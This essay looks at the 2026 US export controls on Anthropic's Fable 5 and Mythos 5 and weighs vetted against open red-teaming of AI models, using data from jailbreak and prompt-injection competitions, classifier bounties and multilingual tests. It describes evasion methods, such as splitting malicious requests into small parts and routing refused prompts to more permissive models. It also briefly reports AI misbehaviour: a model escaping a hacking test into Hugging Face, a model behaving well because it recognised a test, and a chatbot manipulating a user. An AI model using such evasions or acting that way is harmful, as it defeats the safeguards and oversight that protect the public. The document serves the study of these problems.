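Two days after the shutdown, 54 security professionals appealed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Signatories included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and Joe Levy, the head of the security firm Sophos. According to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026), they argued that any good coding assistant has to be able to spot insecure code, and that rival models, including Chinese ones, could already do so. They called it "dangerous" to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries advanced. They also asked for an open and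 scientific process for assessing such risks in future.

The controls stayed in place for another two weeks. In that time, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for tests.

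Anthropic also proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic doubts that anyone can build a model that can't be jailbroken, so an agreed scale would have let both sides discuss how serious a jailbreak was, and not only whether one existed.

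The episode could also discourage people from reporting flaws. A researcher who reports a jailbreak normally expects the company to fix it, not the government to withdraw the model from everyone, including the researcher.

### How a letter made nationality a condition of use

Export controls usually restrict goods, software or technical knowledge that leaves the country. The Commerce Department can publish a general rule or send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. A letter takes effect without the public notice that usually comes with a rule. The department had used such letters before, for example to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic controls and didn't need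 to.

The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so a French engineer in San Francisco can need a licence just as one in Paris would. To apply this rule to a chatbot, the department had to treat the model as controlled technology and using it over the internet as receiving that technology. It did both, so a user's nationality mattered more than their location.

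Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that both steps are new. Earlier rules covered a model's weights, which someone could copy, but not the model itself. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

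The letter relied partly on a rule about products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about those services had a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the rule to require licences for every foreign person. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the legal question undecided.

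Nationality is a poor way to vet safety testers. It doesn't show a person's skill or intentions, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably find someone with an American passport. A government has good reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from a rival's military, and it can prosecute people more easily at home than abroad, but the June letter treated a Canadian academic the same as a Russian intelligence officer.

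The check may also continue after the controls end. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish who their users are.

### How officials chose the approved partners

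The 26 June letter listed the approved organisations in an annex. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, though only for Mythos 5. Access now depended on a person's employer, so a Canadian working for a listed company could use the model but one at a university could not.

Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, so the second letter restored access for only some previous users.

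OpenAI's list was not public either. The company said only that it had shared the names with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Park quotes the memo in *The Federal Gate*.

Neither the executive order nor the published parts of the letters explain what makes a partner trustworthy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that applicants can tell whether they qualify.

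Officials chose these partners mainly to defend other systems with the models, much as the companies do in their own trusted-access tiers. Nothing suggests they looked for people who would be good at finding faults in the models themselves. *Policy Pulse* notes that the "vetted defenders" with early access did not include independent security researchers or people who run flaw-reporting programmes.

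### Who lost access, and what happened to testing

The table includes two later disputes over the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Who lost access | To what | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public everywhere, including academics and independent testers | Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | 12 June to 26 June for Mythos 5, and to 30 June for Fable 5 |
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | 12 June to 26 June, or shortly afterwards |
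| Other Mythos partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | 12 June until at least 30 June |
| Everyone except about 20 partners and invited testers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June to 9 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 before its release | Until at least 1 September, the release date |
| UK AI Security Institute | New American models before their release | Reported from late September to about 11 October |

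Independent researchers had only three days with Fable 5 before it became unavailable for nearly three weeks. No safety study is publicly known to have stopped as a result. Anyone who wanted to compare Fable 5 with other models had to wait, but most projects can survive a delay of that length. The delay probably mattered more to anyone trying to settle the dispute about Amazon's jailbreak, because they couldn't test the jailbreak on Fable 5 until the dispute was over.

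Official and invited testing continued. The American centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and OpenAI said that outside experts would keep attacking GPT-5.6 Sol during the preview. The restrictions therefore mainly affected people who had no agreement with a company or the government.

Foreign governments were in a weaker position than the American government. The UK institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the June letter made no exception for allied testers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The piece argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

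The UK institute's difficulties continued after the controls ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access, although similar American organisations did get it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic had not explained why it did so. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

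Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before British officials did. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The administration then dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again share unreleased models with the UK AI Security Institute, but they are not required to.

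### What the government testers publish

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats a June *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the American centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Senator Ted Budd responded to the report with a letter, released on 26 June, asking the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

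If there was a pause, it was temporary or partial. NIST, the centre's parent body, has since listed evaluations of Z.ai's open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It also lists joint work with the UK institute, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things.

Anyone can download the two Chinese models and repeat the centre's tests. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased American model, so they depend much more on what the centre publishes about it. The public learned the centre's view of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which said the centre's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be accurate, but Anthropic's summary omits what the researchers tried, how long they had and which weaknesses they found.

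The UK institute has been more open about American models. In May it estimated that models' ability to hack without human help was doubling every 4.7 months, and it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out a complete intrusion alone. By early September it had published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Publishing such findings carries some risk for an institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model, though there is no evidence that this was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

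### Tests that outsiders cannot check

Classified testing has advantages. NSA staff know how foreign governments attack computer systems, and they can check whether a model has worked out a technique that is still secret. They can test a model on unfixed flaws without revealing them to attackers. Secrecy also makes it hard for developers to train a model to pass the tests. Budd praises the NSA's expertise in the letter and asks for its work to continue alongside the centre's, with published research where possible.

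When tests are secret, fewer people can catch mistakes in them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. In June, officials may have had classified evidence that Amazon's jailbreak was more dangerous than it looked, or they may have been wrong. Neither Anthropic nor the 54 experts who signed the appeal could tell which.

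The testing rules are secret too. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that agencies had met their deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. An evaluator in London or Toronto therefore couldn't know whether to expect access to the next American model.

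The order's classified test is also narrow, since it measures only hacking ability. A model could deceive its users or treat job applicants unfairly and still get the same result.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests having government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the tests. These centres have secure facilities and have worked with the agencies involved, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra review would take some time, but it would give the NSA a competent second opinion without revealing its methods. It would not help foreign institutes or independent researchers, who would still have to take the results on trust.

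## Does the choice of testers change which failures are found?

Restricting who may test a model hides failures only if the people left out would have found something that the approved testers miss. To see when that is likely, suppose n people test a model and each has the same independent chance, p, of finding a particular flaw. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

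Suppose a model has a flaw that only Khmer speakers would notice, such as an insult that looks harmless in translation, and each Khmer speaker who tests the model has a 5% chance of finding it. A vetted group with two Khmer speakers then has about a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while an open call that attracts sixty has about a 95% chance. Adding a hundred experts who speak only English to the vetted group would not improve its chance.

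By the same formula, vetted testers can also have the better chance of finding a flaw. Suppose another flaw shows up only when a virologist questions a version of the model without safeguards, and each virologist with that access has a 50% chance of finding it. Together, two of them have a 75% chance. An open call can't find it, however many people join, because the company won't give the public that version.

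### Where the formula is too simple

Real testers don't work independently, since many read the same forums and try the same prompts. If the sixty Khmer speakers belonged to six online groups of ten, and everyone in a group tried the same things, they would be no more likely to find the flaw than six independent testers. Their chance would fall from 95% to about 26%. A vetted group has the same problem if the company recruits people who trained together. Sixty is also a generous guess, since the organisers of an open call can't control who turns up.

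Effort varies even more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents through text planted in emails, code and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each, against about 80 each for the other 414. Using 464 as n in the formula will therefore badly overestimate how much testing took place.

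Inviting people doesn't guarantee effort either. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty on its safeguards and counted 183 of them, or 45%, as active. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports a similar rate for an open contest in September 2025, in which 217 of the 504 people who registered took part. When Anthropic added up the queries in a later bounty, it left out users whom its filters had blocked 5% of the time or less, because they might have been using the programme for something other than testing (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

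Skill matters most for hard problems. In the September 2025 contest, run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box, about 98% of active players solved the introductory task but only about 34% solved the last one. Even so, if a third of players can find a flaw, ten players picked at random will almost certainly include one who can, so a small group is enough. A large open call helps most with flaws that very few people would find.

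The tools testers use also affect how often they succeed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges built by the security company Dreadnode. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, yet testers automated only 5.2% of their attempts. People who write scripts may already be better testers, or may pick tasks that suit scripts, so automation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, testers limited to a chat product whose terms restrict scripts are likely to find fewer failures than testers with API accounts.

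Finally, someone has to sort good reports from bad ones. In the 2026 competition, participants formally submitted 67,634 attacks, and fewer than 13% of them worked. The organisers could handle this volume because each task had a fixed goal that software could check. A company that asked the public to report anything worrying would need people to read the reports, and a report of a serious flaw could sit unread among thousands of mistaken ones.

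### What the public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and larger contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their own rules, for example by leaking a patient's records, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The contest covered 22 models and 44 preset scenarios, and every model failed at least once on every kind of behaviour tested.

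In the 2026 competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since been released. The rates are higher than a real attacker would achieve, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

A raw count of successful attacks would be a poor measure of what the public contributed, because one attack on a strong model can reveal more than dozens on a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker open-weight model, worked on Opus.

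A few people found the attacks that worked most widely. The organisers looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 attacks in it came from one person. Three other families each came from a single person.

That could support either side. A company could have invited only the 50 most active people and kept most of the activity, but it would have had to know beforehand who they were, and an open round is a good way to find out. In autumn 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise with NIST that any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then drew the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers, as Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues explain in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), so someone with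 no employer or certificate could qualify by being good at the task.

The two agent competitions show that members of the public can make frontier models fail. They don't show whether a smaller, vetted group would have missed the failures the public found, because neither competition had such a group attack the same models under the same rules.

### Anthropic's invited and public tests

Anthropic has used both an invited bounty and a public challenge to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what Claude replies. In both tests, participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to a list of forbidden questions about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounty, and Anthropic's web page of the same name (2025) adds the results of the public challenge.

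| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| System | A prototype that would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A later version |
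| Feedback | For most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

The public's success and the experts' failure can't be compared directly because the two groups attacked different systems. The experts attacked a prototype that blocked so much that Anthropic could hardly have sold it, while the public attacked an updated version designed to refuse far fewer harmless requests. The public also had help from an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

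The invited and public testers may not have differed much. The invited testers ranged from university professors and experienced contractors to "motivated newcomers", and nothing suggests that they couldn't also enter the public challenge. Anthropic also counted people differently in each test. It counted an invited tester as active after at least 15 queries and three blocks. The public challenge's figure of 339 is the number of people who passed the first question, so it may leave out anyone who failed it.

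Luck could also explain the result. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a group that works for 4,720 hours has about a 28% chance of finding none. In the public challenge, nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, and then four entrants did in the last two. If Anthropic had closed it on the fifth day, both tests would have ended with no universal jailbreak.

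The public challenge shows that a company can let outsiders test its safeguards for a week and learn from the results. Anthropic's ordinary terms would have forbidden all of the roughly 300,000 chats if the company hadn't invited people to take part.

### Languages and countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison of different testers. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, met for half a day to test four language models for biased replies. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in a 12-day online round. IMDA published the results in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

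| | Chosen experts | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Replies reported as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Reports accepted by trained reviewers | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share accepted | 60% | 61% |
| Accepted reports per person | About 25 | About 6 |

The experts were much more productive, but reviewers accepted almost the same share of reports from each group. Flagging a biased reply in one's own language may take less expertise than trying to extract weapons instructions. The time limits and the mix of countries differed between the groups, though, and online participants may have spent only a few minutes on the task. The totals also don't show whether either group found a bias that the other missed.

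Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the experts' successes. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that some testers were more fluent in their own language.

A second challenge, in January 2026, tested whether applications built on language models would give away hidden data. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries took part, and IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts their attempts into four types of attack. Three of the four succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, by margins ranging from one percentage point to 31 (53% against 22%). The fourth type, which played on social and cultural norms, succeeded less often in regional languages (26%) than in English (38%).

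IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary of the results, describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get data out of an application in English. In Khmer, the same application released its data at once in reply to a simple question. The Vietnamese team quickly found a weakness in their own language, but the same approach worked much less well in others, such as Malay, so a Vietnamese speaker is a poor substitute for a Malay speaker.

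The applications ran on two fairly small open-weight models, and some had deliberately weak protection, so the gaps may be narrower in a frontier product. The organisers of the 2026 challenge covered many languages without an open call by asking an institute in each country to nominate five people who spoke the local language. A public contest advertised in English might not have attracted five Khmer speakers.

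### Who triggers a harm and who recognises it

For bias and hate speech, the p in the formula combines two steps. A tester has to get the harmful reply, and somebody has to recognise it as harmful. The best evidence suggests that a person's background affects the second step more than the first.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people attack one of Google's models in 8,360 conversations. When the task was to make the model insult or stereotype a particular group, members of that group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half. The success rates of members and outsiders did not differ significantly.

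The people who judged the conversations afterwards did differ. Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases. The paper gives the outsiders' figure as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the rates were 50% for members and 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark pass.

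A company could therefore recruit a diverse red team and still dismiss its findings because the reviewers don't see the problem. For harms like these, the choice of reviewers may matter as much as the choice of testers.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul, and found that they used their experience of discrimination to devise ways of probing a model for bias. Participants reported stress and negative feelings about their own group, but also a greater sense of control. All 20 came from the targeted group, so the study can't show that others would have found less. The researchers also turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, a sensible precaution that may have excluded some of the people with the worst experiences.

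### Failures found with and without credentials

Some well-known failures came to light through people no company had asked to look for them. One such person is Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned. Kim and colleagues mention another case, Luda Lee, a Korean social chatbot that went offline for a time after the public criticised its discriminatory remarks about minorities. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, published a long conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his marriage.

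Other findings depended on a company's invitation, special versions of a model or professional knowledge.

| Failure or risk | Who found it | Rule that allowed or could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney reproduced scenes from films | An artist | Midjourney's bans would have ended the project if Southen had obeyed them |
| Luda Lee made discriminatory remarks | Members of the public | The chatbot was open to ordinary users |
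| Bing's chatbot declared its love for a user | A journalist | Microsoft had given Roose early access; OpenAI's current ban on unsolicited safety testing might cover similar probing |
| GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice | Testers chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI's invitation let them test the feature before release |
| Anthropic's filter let a little text through after it had detected harmful content | A participant in the invited bounty | The invitation lifted the usual ban on jailbreaking |
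| Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well because it recognised a test | Apollo, an independent evaluator | An agreement with Anthropic gave it access before release |
| OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face staff | Only OpenAI could run the test, which used an unreleased model and reduced refusals |
| Medical AI systems posed clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked | Medical professionals | Organisers had to admit people without a technical background |

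Southen and the users of Luda Lee needed no special access, and Roose needed only early access to a product meant for the public. Typing the prompts took no technical skill, but someone had to think of them or notice that the reply was wrong. Southen knew films well enough to recognise the scenes. Checking testers' employers would not identify people with that kind of knowledge, and might exclude them.

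Early access sometimes changes when people find a failure more than whether they find it. Users would probably have noticed GPT-4o copying their voices soon after release, but OpenAI's testers found the problem early enough for the company to add safeguards first. However, an outsider with only the finished product could not have repeated OpenAI's hacking test.

The list can't show which approach finds more failures, because journalists and artists publish what they find, while companies can keep the results of invited testing to themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many failures its hired testers have found.

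### How the task shapes the findings

Organisers also influence the results by deciding what testers should look for. Weidinger and colleagues sorted nearly 15,000 conversations by topic. Most came from three red-teaming exercises: their own, an earlier one at Anthropic and a public event at the hacking conference DEF CON. Real users had flagged the rest because a model did something undesirable.

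The exercises produced very different results. Conversations from Anthropic's exercise were mostly about crime, other malicious acts and sexual stories. At DEF CON, passwords and other personal data were common. In Weidinger and colleagues' own exercise, more than 40% of conversations were about racial or gender bias, because the instructions asked for it. The DEF CON event left large gaps even though it was public. The researchers conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than detailed ones.

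None of the three exercises matched the problems that real users flagged. About 30% of the flagged conversations involved advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the red-teaming conversations. Another 13% involved software or images, which came up in only 12 of roughly 11,600 red-teaming conversations. Some of this mismatch is harmless, since users also flag replies that are merely useless, and the researchers' own exercise didn't let people upload documents. The exercises also used different people and models, so the instructions can't explain every difference. Still, a model could pass all three exercises and give users bad advice.

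Rewards can influence which failures testers look for. To test its new safeguards, Anthropic announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. A report that Claude marked down job applicants with foreign names would have earned nothing. Money can also draw testers towards flaws in the contest. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited Anthropic's grading and did less to defeat the filters. Singapore's 2024 challenge gave three points for getting a biased reply with one prompt and one point for getting it with three, and 86% of the successes took a single prompt. Testers could easily have missed biases that emerge slowly over a long conversation.

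**Instructions.** Singapore also told its testers to behave like ordinary users, not attackers. That suits a study of everyday bias, but it rules out most of what a criminal would try. Lists of harms also have gaps. South Korea's experts gave priority to gender, geography and physical appearance, but prejudice against graduates of regional universities, the subject of Kim and colleagues' study, fits only partly under geography. Such gaps can persist after an exercise if developers reuse its prompts to test later models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts, so they are poor at capturing harms to people who use other languages.

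After the 2026 agent competition, the organisers gave all the attacks to the British and American government institutes. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they hadn't worked on any closed model. This keeps working attacks away from criminals, but it also stops independent researchers from checking most of the findings. Kennedy and colleagues don't name the US government body involved in the in-person exercise that followed the 2024 NIST pilot, or the four organisations whose products their team attacked, so readers can't find out whether anyone fixed the problems.

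The bounty Anthropic launched in May 2025 was again by invitation, but people without an invitation could now also report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they had found on public forums.

### What a fair comparison would measure

To compare vetted and open testing properly, organisers would have to give both groups of testers the same model version, safeguards, tools and rewards. They would report results per hour of work as well as per person. Reviewers would include people from the communities that the model might harm, and would judge each report without knowing which group it came from.

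The main result should be the number of distinct flaws, weighted by severity. Sixty-three versions of one attack would count as one flaw. The organisers should also report which flaws only one group found, how long reviewers spent on useless reports, and how many flaws the developer fixed. They should weigh any harm caused by people who misused the open test against its benefits.

The overlap between the groups' findings would help to estimate how many flaws both had missed. Suppose the vetted group found 40 flaws and the open group 60, with 20 in common. The open group would have found half of the vetted group's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all flaws, so the total would be about 120. Since the groups found 80 different flaws between them, about 40 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. Here the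 estimate would probably be too low, because flaws that are hard for one group to find are often hard for the other.

A cheaper design would need only one open contest. Organisers could ask entrants for the credentials that a company normally requires, let everyone take part regardless, and then work out which flaws the qualified entrants would have found by themselves. This would measure how many findings are lost when a company requires an identity check or an affiliation, though it wouldn't cover tests that need secret models or deep access.

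No published study appears to have made either comparison with a frontier model. Singapore's 2024 challenge came closest, and its organisers may already have enough data for a partial answer. They hold reports they accepted from both experts and online participants, who looked for the same kinds of bias. For the countries and models that both rounds covered, they could count the biases that only one group found.

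## How much misuse does vetting stop, and whom does it exclude?

Opening a test to more people may uncover more failures, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse what the test produces. Vetting reduces that risk but makes access harder for honest testers. Nobody has measured either effect well, so most of the evidence comes from misuse that companies caught and from accidents at organisations they trusted.

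### The case for strict vetting

Some tests produce material that would help an attacker. To measure how much Claude could help someone planning a biological attack, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. A terrorist would want any plan that scored well, and would want the version of Claude without safeguards even more. If Anthropic had run the trial as an open contest, it would have given that version to anyone who signed up.

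Criminals already get a good deal of help from models that still have their safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. With Claude's help, they went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less well when the developer split the job into small, harmless-looking requests. A company that knows who is making such requests has a better chance of noticing their combined purpose.

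Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most heavily protected models. Strict controls could explain this, but these models were also newer, few people could use Mythos, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

The case for vetting is strongest in biology, where a single mistake could kill many people. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, wants companies to limit the most capable biological tools to trusted researchers. He argues in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* for denying them to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, because those countries still develop banned weapons.

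### Suspicious users with respectable jobs

Anthropic's report describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. It calls the people involved "working scientists" and does not claim that they intended harm.

| Research | Institutional backing | What Anthropic's safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the grant application |
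| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A "credible institutional context" | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A state-associated disease laboratory | Let the user draft a full grant application with Opus 5 in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | A state-supported programme | Mostly allowed the work |
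| Redesigning toxins | A national research programme | Mostly allowed the work |

All five projects had some institutional backing, so a check that required only a university post or a laboratory's letterhead might have admitted all of their users. To keep them out, a company would have to judge the country, the institution or the research itself. Anthropic bars users in certain countries, but these users had got round that rule with relays or American servers.

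Judging the research is difficult because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Asking about intentions may not help either. The report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so they could have answered a vetting team's questions honestly and passed.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes, which would check accounts and institutions and keep enough data to detect misuse. This is a reasonable approach when filters can't distinguish a painkiller project from a poison project. But the five cases also show that a user's affiliation is weak evidence of safety, so the programmes would have to rely heavily on monitoring after approval.

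Banning people had limited effect. The chikungunya application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator also improved a system that sent biology prompts to more permissive models. Before each release, an automatic test checked that any prompt Claude would refuse went to another model. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator had described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

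Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. A rule excluding everyone at those institutions would have stopped mostly harmless work.

### A screening example

Suppose 10,000 people apply to an AI company for looser safeguards, and 1% of them mean harm. The company's vetting admits 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. These rates are invented, since no company appears to have published its own.

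Of the 100 malicious applicants, the company blocks 90 and admits 10. Of the 9,900 honest applicants, it admits 8,910 and turns away 990, or 11 for each attacker it blocks. The vetting still does a lot of good, because only about one in 900 of the people admitted is malicious, compared with one in 100 of all applicants.

More generally, let m be the share of applicants who are malicious, h the share of honest applicants admitted, and b the share of malicious applicants blocked. Vetting then turns away (1 − m)(1 − h) / (m × b) honest applicants for each malicious applicant it blocks. The table shows the effect of changing one of these shares at a time.

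| Change | Attackers blocked | Attackers admitted | Honest people turned away | Honest people turned away per attacker blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 990 | 11 |
| Only 0.1% mean harm | 9 | 1 | 999 | 111 |
| 10% mean harm | 900 | 100 | 900 | 1 |
| Vetting admits 99% of honest applicants | 90 | 10 | 99 | 1.1 |
| Vetting admits half of malicious applicants | 50 | 50 | 990 | About 20 |

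Two companies that vet applicants equally carefully could therefore get very different results, depending on who applies. A scheme that attracts few attackers will turn away many honest people for each attacker it catches, unless it very rarely rejects an honest applicant by mistake.

Whether refusing 11 honest applicants to block one attacker is too many depends on what the attacker would have done. If each wrongful refusal costs $2,000 in lost work, honest applicants lose $22,000 for every attacker the company blocks. That loss is worth accepting to stop someone from holding a hospital's records to ransom, but not to stop someone from making a chatbot swear. For access that could help someone build a pathogen, a company could justify refusing far more honest applicants for each attacker it blocks.

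#### What blocked attackers do next

Blocked attackers may switch to another model. If 60 of the 90 could do the same damage with an open-weight model, the vetting would prevent only 30 attacks, and the company would turn away 33 honest people for each attack prevented.

The share who can switch probably varies a lot by task. A fraudster can get a convincing email from a fairly ordinary model, but someone who needs help at the limit of what AI can do loses more by using a weaker model. For example, the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, exchanging thousands of messages over several weeks but, in Anthropic's estimate, getting mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The research continued, with less help than a stronger model could have given.

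Honest users can sometimes switch models too. Hugging Face's staff did so when commercial models refused to analyse the July attack, because they could use any model capable of the analysis. But a researcher studying whether Claude's safeguards work has to test Claude, so refusing them access can end the project, whereas it may only delay an attacker.

### What a credential cannot guarantee

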